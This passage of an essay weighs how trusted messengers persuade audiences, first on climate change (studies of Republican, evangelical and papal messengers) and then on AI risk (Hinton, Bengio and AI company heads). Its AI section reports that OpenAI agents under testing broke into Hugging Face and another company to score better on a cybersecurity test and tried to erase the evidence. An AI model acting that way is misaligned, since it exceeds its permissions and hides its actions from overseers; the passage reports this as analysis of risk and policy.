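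Turnout is a less certain measure of how much Thunberg's turn to Gaza hurt the movement. Before the German election of February 2025, a strike in Berlin drew 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with about 20,000 before the 2021 election, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants*. Gaza could explain the drop, but so could the energy crisis, the backlash against Last Generation and three years of Greens in government. Green European Journal's *What Happened to Germany’s Climate Movement* describes the war as fragmenting groups such as Fridays for Future. That is a different problem from Thunberg's opinions, since members would have argued about Gaza without her. Comparing national branches that broke with her to those that didn't would be a better test. The German vote studies can't help, because they measured strikes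 before she turned to Gaza. Fabel and colleagues caution that they studied the movement before its leaders spoke out on other issues.

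## Climate messengers chosen for conservative audiences

The German strikers had Neubauer as well as Thunberg. Some American campaigners have gone further and stopped looking for one person everyone will listen to. They choose speakers whom a sceptical group already sees as its own, such as a general for people who admire the armed forces or an evangelical for evangelicals. Most of these speakers are little known, so researchers can test them in field experiments, which they couldn't do with Gore or Thunberg.

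### Bob Inglis and Katharine Hayhoe

Bob Inglis, a Republican, represented a very conservative part of South Carolina in Congress for twelve years, in two spells beginning in 1993 and 2005. In The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, he recalled that when he first arrived he knew nothing about climate change except that Al Gore wanted action on it, and "that was the end of the inquiry for me". His account is a clear example of an out-party cue. His son later urged him to take the environment seriously, and he saw some of the evidence himself on trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee. In 2009 he introduced a bill to tax carbon and cut payroll taxes in return.

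Katharine Hayhoe is a Canadian climate scientist at Texas Tech University and an evangelical Christian. White evangelical Protestants are the most sceptical major religious group in the United States on climate change, according to Veldman, Wald and colleagues. When Hayhoe speaks to evangelicals, she separates the evidence from matters of faith. She says she doesn't "believe in" climate change, because it is not a religion.

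### Videos in two congressional districts

Inglis and Hayhoe appear in videos that Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested for *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021). The other speakers were Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general, and Jerry Taylor, a Republican and former sceptic who ran a think tank. Keys talked about military bases threatened by rising seas. Grist reported that Inglis promised jobs and wealth without bigger government, while Hayhoe described clean energy as "protecting our way of life".

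The researchers picked one district near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. Both parties were strong in each, and the team expected people with politically mixed neighbours to be easier to persuade. Within the districts, they randomly chose which zip codes would get the videos. The videos were aimed at conservatives with middling views on the climate and ran in those zip codes for a month in the summer of 2019, on Facebook, YouTube and other websites. People in the treatment group received about seven each.

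The team surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 after it, half of them in zip codes with the advertisements. The second survey included 540 Republicans. The Journalist's Resource gives their answers:

| Belief | Republicans without the videos | Republicans with the videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% |
| Humans cause it | 19% | 29% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% |

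If the Republicans were split evenly between the two groups, each difference has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. So the 7-point difference on whether warming is real could be chance, but the other two differences probably aren't. The true margins are somewhat wider, because neighbours in the same zip code tend to resemble one another.

This field experiment is better evidence than a survey experiment, but it doesn't isolate a messenger effect. People in the other zip codes saw no campaign videos, whereas a test of the messenger would have shown some of them the same script read by a Democrat or an unknown scientist. Democrats in the areas with the videos also moved, by 6 points on whether warming is real and 9 on whether humans cause it, almost as much as Republicans did, although the campaign was aimed at conservatives. Some of the effect may have come simply from seeing a clear climate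 advertisement seven times.

Nobody knows how long the change lasted, because Goldberg's team didn't survey people again. It may have faded, as British viewers' motivation did after *The Age of Stupid*. The team also didn't measure votes or test the videos in solidly Republican districts.

### A lecture at evangelical colleges

*Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs* (2017), by Brian Webb and Doug Hayhoe, found that students at an evangelical college accepted more climate science after hearing a lecture by Katharine Hayhoe, and that a recording worked as well as a live talk. *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change* (2019), which they wrote with Mark Bloom, repeated the study at three evangelical colleges, in New York State, Texas and Canada.

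The largest change came at Dallas Baptist University, which had the most conservative students. The share who thought global warming was happening rose from 51% to 87%, according to Physics World's *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate* (2019). When students there answered the questions again a month later, most of the gains were still statistically significant.

Some students saw a version of the talk without the Christian material. That version worked just as well, except on a question about Christian responsibility. Doug Hayhoe concluded that a gifted speaker who wasn't known as an evangelical might do equally well if a church or Christian college hosted the talk. That is a reasonable guess, but the study varied only the content. Every student heard the same woman in the same kind of place, so the results can't show whether the speaker, the college or the evidence persuaded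 them.

Calvin Beisner attacked the study in *What if evangelical students heard more than one side*, an article in The Christian Post. He founded the Cornwall Alliance, an evangelical group that opposes costly climate policies. He pointed out that the published paper didn't disclose that Doug Hayhoe is Katharine Hayhoe's father. It should have, though the relationship doesn't make the students' answers wrong. He also objected that students who hear only one side of an argument will move towards it. Beisner has an interest in the matter, since the paper named his group as an opponent to be countered, but this objection is a good one, because most evangelicals who hear Katharine Hayhoe outside a lecture room will also hear people like him.

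### The same message from different speakers

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of the messenger. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs describe theirs in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). They gave 1,338 people an article in which Senator Inhofe dismissed climate science. All but one group also read a correction, which ended with the same quotation about the scientific consensus, attributed to a Republican congressman, a Democratic senator or James Hansen.

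In Benegal and Scruggs's experiment, Republicans and independents changed their views most when a Republican corrected misinformation about climate change. On how serious climate change is, the Republican source was as much as 15% more effective than the scientific one. Even Democrats agreed with the science more after a correction from a Republican than after one from a Democrat. Benegal and Scruggs think a Republican who contradicts the party is persuasive because the statement is surprising and may hurt the speaker. If Merkley and Stecula are right that Republicans had heard about climate change mostly from Democrats, a supportive Republican would have stood out.

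The comparison with scientists is less reliable than the comparison between parties, because a scientist less outspoken than Hansen might have done better. Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, or fewer than 70 for each version.

A later experiment on climate change, vaccines and Covid was less encouraging. In *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021), Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues tested corrections that cited a scientific consensus. According to PoliSciData's *Consensus Beats Partisanship?*, a source from the reader's own party did not make the corrections more effective, but a source from the opposing party made them less credible. This suggests that a campaign gains more by avoiding speakers from the opposing party than by finding one from the audience's own.

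*The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) compared more kinds of speaker by showing 1,850 Americans an appeal for clean energy that presented climate change as a threat to either the environment or national security. The appeal came from unnamed groups, climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders or Democratic leaders. The table shows how Republicans responded to the environmental version, compared with Republicans who read it without a named source. All three questions used seven-point scales.

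| Source of the appeal | Scientists agree that humans are the main cause | Support for clean energy laws | Human-caused climate change is a hoax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republican leaders | +0.60 | +0.51 | −0.16 |
| Democratic leaders | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.60 |
| Military leaders | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Climate scientists | +0.54 | +0.11 | +0.43 |

Bolsen and colleagues conclude that Republican leaders can win over sceptical Republicans and that Democratic leaders can make them more suspicious. The figures fit the first claim, but the backlash against Democrats is doubtful, because belief that climate change is a hoax was also about half a point higher than in the comparison group when the appeal came from generals or scientists. More likely, the comparison group happened to contain Republicans who were less suspicious to begin with. Scientists also did almost as well as Republican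 leaders at convincing Republicans that a consensus exists, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

Military leaders did best on national security. Republicans who read the security appeal from them rated climate change as a greater threat to national security, by 0.47 points on a five-point scale, but their support for clean energy laws barely changed. Scientists did worst with the security appeal, which made participants as a whole less convinced that climate change was happening and less willing to support the laws.

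All these results need to be replicated. Each version had only about 56 Republican readers, and the researchers used a lenient significance threshold that a comparison would pass by chance about one time in five. Of the 56 comparisons among Republicans, 14 passed, while about 11 would be expected to pass by chance.

Larger studies suggest the effects are real but small. In *Processing political misinformation*, an experiment on false claims by Donald Trump, corrections from Republicans worked better than corrections from Democrats or neutral sources, but the source accounted for less than 1% of the variation in belief. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested ten well-known approaches on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. A plain statement of the scientific consensus increased belief in warming the most, but only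 by a few percentage points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*. The 16-point difference in Goldberg's field experiment would probably shrink in a replication.

### Pope Francis and conservative Catholics

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical, or formal letter to the Church, calling for urgent action on climate change. He looked like an ideal messenger for reaching conservative American Catholics, since he led their church and belonged to neither American party.

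Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, surveyed Americans shortly before and after the encyclical appeared. They found no general rise in concern about the climate. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more worried than liberals who hadn't, while conservatives who had heard of it were less worried than conservatives who hadn't. Conservative Catholics who knew of it also gave the Pope less credibility on climate change. Li's team think these Catholics resolved a conflict between church and party by keeping their view of the climate and trusting the Pope less on the subject.

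The survey doesn't prove that the encyclical caused this. Conservatives who follow the news closely were more likely to have heard of the letter, and they may already have been more sceptical of climate change and of Francis. Gallup found that the share of American conservatives with a favourable view of him fell from 72% in early 2014 to 45% in July 2015. But he had also criticised capitalism in that period, and his rating also fell among liberals, by about half as much.

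*The Francis Effect* (2015), by Edward Maibach and colleagues, is more positive. That autumn, after the Pope had visited the United States and addressed Congress, about a third of American Catholics said he had influenced their views on global warming, and more Catholics were worried about it than in the spring. These results are compatible with the earlier finding, because Catholics as a whole can become more worried even if conservative Catholics resist. The one-third figure may also be unreliable, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

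Leaders whom Francis's audience also trusted were quick to reply to him, which didn't happen to Hayhoe in the college lectures. Jeb Bush, a Catholic then running for the Republican presidential nomination, said that he didn't get his economic policy from the Pope. This let Republican Catholics ignore the Pope on carbon while still respecting him on religion. Nobody has tested this explanation by randomly adding such a reply to a matched speaker's message, but it fits Hayhoe's experience outside the colleges. She wrote a chapter for a book on the environment that Newt Gingrich was preparing. Gingrich dropped the chapter in late 2011, after the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh mocked the idea of including it.

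A matched speaker therefore has the best chance with undecided people, on a question of fact, before their party's leaders have told them what to think of the speaker. When the issue already divides the parties, sharing the audience's party seems to help more than sharing its religion. However, the evidence for this comes from comparing very different studies, and audiences can also reject a speaker from their own party.

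### What happened to Inglis

In June 2010 Inglis lost his party's primary to Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, who took about 70% of the vote in the runoff. Campaigners often attribute the defeat to his speaking up about the climate. Inglis himself considers climate his worst heresy, but he had also voted for the bank bailout of 2008, opposed sending more troops to Iraq, and voted to rebuke a fellow South Carolina Republican for shouting "You lie!" at President Obama.

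The eight House Republicans who voted for the cap-and-trade bill in 2009 are a rough comparison for Inglis, who didn't vote for it because he preferred his own carbon tax. Five of the eight kept their House seats in 2010, and a sixth won a seat in the Senate. One lost a Senate primary, and one had left the House to become secretary of the army. Most represented places with many moderate voters, so supporting climate action was probably much riskier in a district like Inglis's.

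Republicans in moderate districts face a different risk, which is losing to a Democrat. In 2018 Benegal and Scruggs named Carlos Curbelo, a Florida Republican, as someone who might be especially persuasive. He proposed a carbon tax that July and lost his seat to a Democrat in November, in a district that Hillary Clinton had won easily in 2016. If Republicans who speak up are convincing because they are taking a political risk, campaigners will struggle to find many who are still in office.

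Inglis never returned to Congress. In 2012 he founded a group at George Mason University to win conservatives over to climate action, and he was still making that case in the 2019 videos.

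## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio: scientists who warn about AI

A Republican who breaks with the party on climate change may be persuasive partly because speaking out could hurt them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have a similar advantage when they warn about AI, because they helped invent it.

Hinton spent much of his career at the University of Toronto working on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Google bought his start-up in 2013, and he worked there until May 2023, when he left to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that Hinton regretted his life's work because it can be hard to stop bad actors from misusing it. That October he told *60 Minutes* that AI systems might one day rewrite their own code and manipulate the people who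 could switch them off, according to Fortune (2023). In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The prize was for work on neural networks, but reporters also mention it when they write about his forecasts.

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Hinton did not sign it. On 25 July Bengio testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate, alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He said AI as capable as people might arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. He asked for international rules and for research into defences against AI that escapes control. In November 2023 governments at a summit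 at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, with Bengio as its chair.

Hansen ran a NASA institute while he campaigned, so officials could alter his testimony and vet his interviews. Nobody has that power over Hinton, a 78-year-old retired professor. He advises the British government unofficially, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop safer AI. Critics can point out that LawZero will find donors more easily if people are frightened, although Bengio was warning about AI before he founded it.

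Hinton's change of mind probably helps him. In the experiments by Attari and colleagues, a researcher who had stopped wasting energy was about as credible as one who had always been frugal. But Hinton can't undo his past the way someone can move to a smaller house.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to erase the evidence. On 16 September, Hinton briefed members of Congress at a closed-door meeting called by Senator Bernie Sanders. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described the meeting beforehand as bipartisan. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed two other speakers, the campaigner Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in.

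Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican to attend, the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). Hansen's 1988 hearing drew senators from both parties, and because it was public, anyone can read what he said. There is no transcript of Hinton's briefing.

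Twelve days later Hinton and Bengio joined more than 20 other researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, in a paper on what they call an intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over the research that improves AI, so that years of progress happen in months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the argument. Only a few thousand people do the most advanced AI research. Developers can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side, so a system that could do this research would add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those copies would help build a better system, which would do the research better still.

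The paper describes this as far from certain. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists several things that could prevent it, including a shortage of computing power, long training runs and research tasks that prove hard to automate. But the paper calls on governments to prepare now by placing auditors inside AI companies, limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and making sure somebody can shut down dangerous experiments.

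In November, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience at the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of AI taking control of the world within three years. Hinton said he had been telling people it might happen within ten years, but Christiano was talking about the next 18 months, which was "terrifying". He promised to tell a group of government leaders that Friday. On 13 November he addressed the European Union's heads of government in Dublin, and *'Godfather of AI' warns humanity could be 'toast'* (Burne, 2026) reported his warning.

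### Forecasts and measurements

In December 2024 Hinton estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). In a November 2026 television interview reported by the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, he endorsed other researchers' estimate of more than 10% within ten years. If spread evenly over the thirty years, the risk in his earlier estimate would be 3 to 7% in the first ten. He has therefore become more worried, or at least thinks the danger is closer.

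These percentages are a different kind of number from Hansen's 99%. Hansen calculated his from the temperature record, so anyone with the data could repeat the calculation or dispute its assumptions. AI has never caused an extinction, so Hinton has no such record, and his figure is a judgement. People have to make judgements about unprecedented dangers, and a considered guess by someone who knows the technology is better than nothing. But listeners can't check it, so they have to decide how far they trust Hinton.

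The three-year forecast is another step removed from evidence, because Hinton was passing on someone else's judgement. As recently as September, Christiano had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over three years at 15%. In Toronto he spoke of something like a coin flip, but only if companies build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. Some headlines left out both Christiano and the condition. Știrile ProTV in Romania and NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir"* (2026) in Turkey attributed the three-year warning to Hinton himself. Journalists had been similarly careless in reporting Hansen's 99%.

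The September paper offers more measurable evidence, citing figures from Anthropic that Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

A trend that steep deserves attention, but it is a poor substitute for a temperature record. Anthropic produced the figures about itself and used its own AI models to rate how much of the work AI was leading, whereas weather stations and satellites belong to many institutions that have no product to sell. The figures also measure what AI can do, while Hinton and Bengio's main fear is that people will lose control of it. Hansen used well-tested physics and a climate model to connect the warming trend to greenhouse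 gases. The connection between AI's growing abilities and a loss of control rests mostly on argument, along with incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. That incident showed that agents can evade restrictions and act together against their developers' wishes, but not that they could overpower a society trying to stop them.

The paper proposes, among other measures, that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving and whether AI influences important research decisions. If governments agreed, outsiders could at least check whether the trend is real.

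### The International AI Safety Report

Climate campaigners can answer sceptics by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which in 2021 called it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. Government delegates approve the summary of each main report line by line, so a minister who rejects the findings is usually rejecting something their own government accepted.

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest equivalent that Hinton and Bengio have. It reviews published research on what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well the available safeguards work. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The 2026 report had more than 100 contributors and an advisory panel that included nominees of more than 30 countries. Policymakers can therefore consult a survey of the evidence that doesn't depend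 on a company's press release or one scientist's interviews.

The 2025 report gives less support to the warnings of extinction. It says that experts disagree widely about loss of control, which some find implausible and others likely, but that they broadly agreed the AI systems of the time could not cause it. Hinton can cite the report as evidence that respected researchers take the danger seriously, but it doesn't endorse his percentages or Christiano's three years.

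Governments also have less of a stake in the conclusions. They nominate advisers, but the writers decide what the report says. The writers therefore don't have to bargain over wording as the climate panel does, but governments are free to ignore the result. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI, which may in time carry more weight with governments.

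AI scientists had a scientific assessment to point to sooner than Hansen did. The climate panel published its first assessment two years after he testified, while the interim AI report appeared a year after Hinton left Google. But the climate panel could draw on decades of measurements and on physics that the US National Academy of Sciences had reviewed in 1979. Much of what the AI report examines is only a few years old, and parts of it go out of date within months. Its team issued two updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was too slow.

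Bengio's two roles could also conflict. The report makes no policy recommendations, while the September paper he signed asks for a speed limit on AI progress. In 2025 he and Hinton also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The results on scientist-advocates suggest that the public will tolerate such advocacy, but opponents of regulation can now say that he is no longer neutral.

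### Yann LeCun's objection

LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, was chief AI scientist at Meta when Hinton began his campaign. In April 2023 he called Hinton's fear of an AI takeover "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily". The following month he wrote that Hinton's predictions about jobs had been "totally wrong", as the New Statesman reported. He had a point about radiologists. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, but hospitals still need them.

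LeCun has two main arguments. He thinks that systems trained mainly on text don't understand the physical world or plan well enough to match human intelligence, whatever they score on tests. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In his view, people want power because they evolved as social animals, and an AI system will have whatever goals its engineers give it. He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

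Hinton replies that a capable AI system may seek power without loving it, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more control over events. When the New Statesman's interviewer asked why people couldn't simply turn off a threatening machine, he said, "You will be completely dependent on it by then." Bengio adds that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI system has the goals its designers intended, and that the burden of proof should lie with those who want to build it anyway.

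LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio mainly about whether engineers can make AI safe the way they made jet aircraft safe, by studying crashes and correcting the faults. LeCun assumes they can. Hinton and Bengio fear that a system could become capable enough to resist correction, and that people might then be unable to recover from its first serious failure.

The events of 2026 suggest that "easily" is too strong. OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its own agents, but about 1,200 of them reached the internet without permission. The company later paused training of its most capable models. LeCun could fairly answer that people noticed the failure and responded to it, as his account predicts. The break-in also doesn't show whether today's methods lead to AI far beyond human ability.

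Hansen's colleague Manabe was only unwilling to say that human-made warming had already begun, whereas LeCun disputes whether the danger exists at all. When LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto in June 2023, about two-thirds of the audience agreed at the start that AI poses an existential threat, and slightly fewer agreed at the end.

Hinton is more worried than most AI researchers, but he is not an outlier. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at about 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put it at 10% or more. Most of the researchers who received the survey didn't answer, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

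For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than staff at the leading companies. The staff may know more, since they see systems before the public does, but they also work among people who expect AI to improve quickly. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at coding and research for their own use. If they are right, independent scientists will find it harder to check either side's claims.

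### Public trust in AI scientists

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center used national surveys to compare Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated AI scientists lowest in the results, published in 2025, largely because they doubted that AI scientists were careful about unintended consequences. Conservatives and liberals differed less over AI scientists than over climate scientists.

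This may be less bad for Hinton and Bengio than it looks, because someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless already partly agrees with them. The survey measured views of the profession as a whole, though, so it can't show whether people exempt the scientists who criticise it. The smaller political gap is more clearly good news, but it could widen if Hinton keeps appearing with Sanders. The two had already shared a stage at Georgetown University in November 2025. Republican viewers could take the pairing as a cue from the opposing party even if Hinton doesn't endorse Sanders's other policies.

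Hinton also believes that AI may already be conscious, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World*. Many of his colleagues reject that idea, and a listener who finds it absurd may discount his main warning too.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of such warnings in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the complaint that Hinton and Bengio draw attention away from more immediate problems. But the experiments compared messages, not speakers, so they can't show whether a warning has more effect when it comes from Hinton.

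Opinion polls provide little evidence of how Hinton's departure from Google affected public concern about AI. In January 2023, before he spoke out, a Monmouth University poll found that 55% of Americans were worried that AI could one day threaten the human race, up from 44% in 2015. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 Americans in mid-May, two weeks after the news of his departure, 61% said that AI could threaten humanity's future. But the two polls used different questions, and millions of people had started using ChatGPT in the meantime.

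### Laws and official bodies

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for the government, opened in November 2023, six months after Hinton left Google. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money. Ministers announced the taskforce on 24 April, a week before the news of Hinton's departure, so he can't have caused that decision. Bengio had signed the pause letter a month before the announcement, but so had more than a thousand other people. The two scientists have a better claim to some credit for the Bletchley Park summit, which the prime minister announced in June 2023. By then both had signed the short statement on extinction risk, but the heads of the leading AI companies had signed it too, and the prime minister had met them in person.

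Bengio's influence is clearest in the International AI Safety Report, which he chaired. He chose many of its writers, and his standing probably helped to recruit them. However, governments commissioned the report, and another chair could have produced one.

Hinton and Bengio both endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI systems to take precautions against catastrophe. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A weaker law followed in 2025, requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It drew on advice from an expert group the governor appointed after his veto. The two scientists may have helped keep attention on the subject, but their support wasn't enough to prevent the veto.

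The break-in at Hugging Face probably did more than the September briefing to prompt action in Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded to it with a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. According to SBS, the break-in also led Senate leaders of both parties to reopen talks on older proposals. Kennedy said after hearing Hinton that even a 1% chance of disaster would be worth taking seriously. He had his own shutdown bill, but when he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected.

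Hinton had little influence on the European Union's AI Act, since the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when he was still at Google. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in Dublin that critics had once accused the law of stifling innovation and that now "we get a lot of praise". She also compared testing advanced AI to testing medicines, as McCurry reports in *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Hinton had made the same comparison in an interview with *El País*, so she may have taken it from him, though many other people use it.

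According to NTV, the Dublin meeting was the first at which EU leaders discussed AI as a strategic subject of its own. Hinton made a strong case there for global regulation, but the Latvian prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said on his way in that there were far more important issues. The leaders will discuss AI again in Belgium on 5 February 2027.

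## Heads of AI companies who warn about their own product

Hinton left Google before he began warning the public about AI. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk give similar warnings while they run companies that build and sell it. Amodei was a senior researcher at Altman's OpenAI until he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started another AI company, xAI, in 2023.

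Oil companies helped pay for the campaigns that cast doubt on climate science. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe while continuing to build it.

### From a single sentence to a call for a slowdown

Musk registered xAI in March 2023. Later that month he, like Bengio, signed the letter asking for a six-month pause. In May Altman told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Two weeks later he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which ranked the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not commit its signers to any action.

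The warnings became more specific in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company while trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He said on a podcast that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

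On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. OpenAI then endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

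The letter is better evidence of what people in the industry believe than an essay by one chief executive, because more than a thousand employees of competing companies are unlikely to share a marketing plan. But the signers asked for the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown. Those at Anthropic were also agreeing with their chief executive by signing. And the letter can't show what the many colleagues who didn't sign think.

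Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies had to slow the improvement of their AI models because AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors. He also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers.

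He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training AI models. He said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them.

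Altman agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a much weaker position than Amodei's because withholding a product does nothing about AI that speeds up research inside the company, the first of Amodei's two reasons.

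Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less receptive. In August he had published a manifesto against developers who expect AI to "eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance", as Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reported. After Amodei's essay he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat. On 23 September Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the United Nations Security Council, the Associated Press reported.

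### The White House accord and the November essays

President Trump had already rejected a slowdown when he invited technology executives to the White House on 29 September. Six of them signed a one-page accord with him: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to test them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee it all.

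The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". None of its four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, and an outside auditor may not get the access Amodei had proposed for evaluators. Its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signers and their host understood the accord differently. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

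Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record. Eleven days later Amodei set out five principles for a federal law in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, and give the government power over the pace of development. Under the last two principles, according to the Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help train its successors, and officials could halt work on a model that had become too powerful to contain.

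He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next large model by at least six weeks. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own essay arguing for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

### Confession, advertisement or barrier to rivals

A seller who admits that his product is dangerous risks losing customers, so he may be easier to believe, like a Republican who breaks with the party on climate. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the newsletter writer Ojha took roughly this view of an essay that Amodei published in January 2026. She mentioned the usual suspicion that he was protecting his market position but rejected it, because she believed he felt obliged to describe what he thought was coming.

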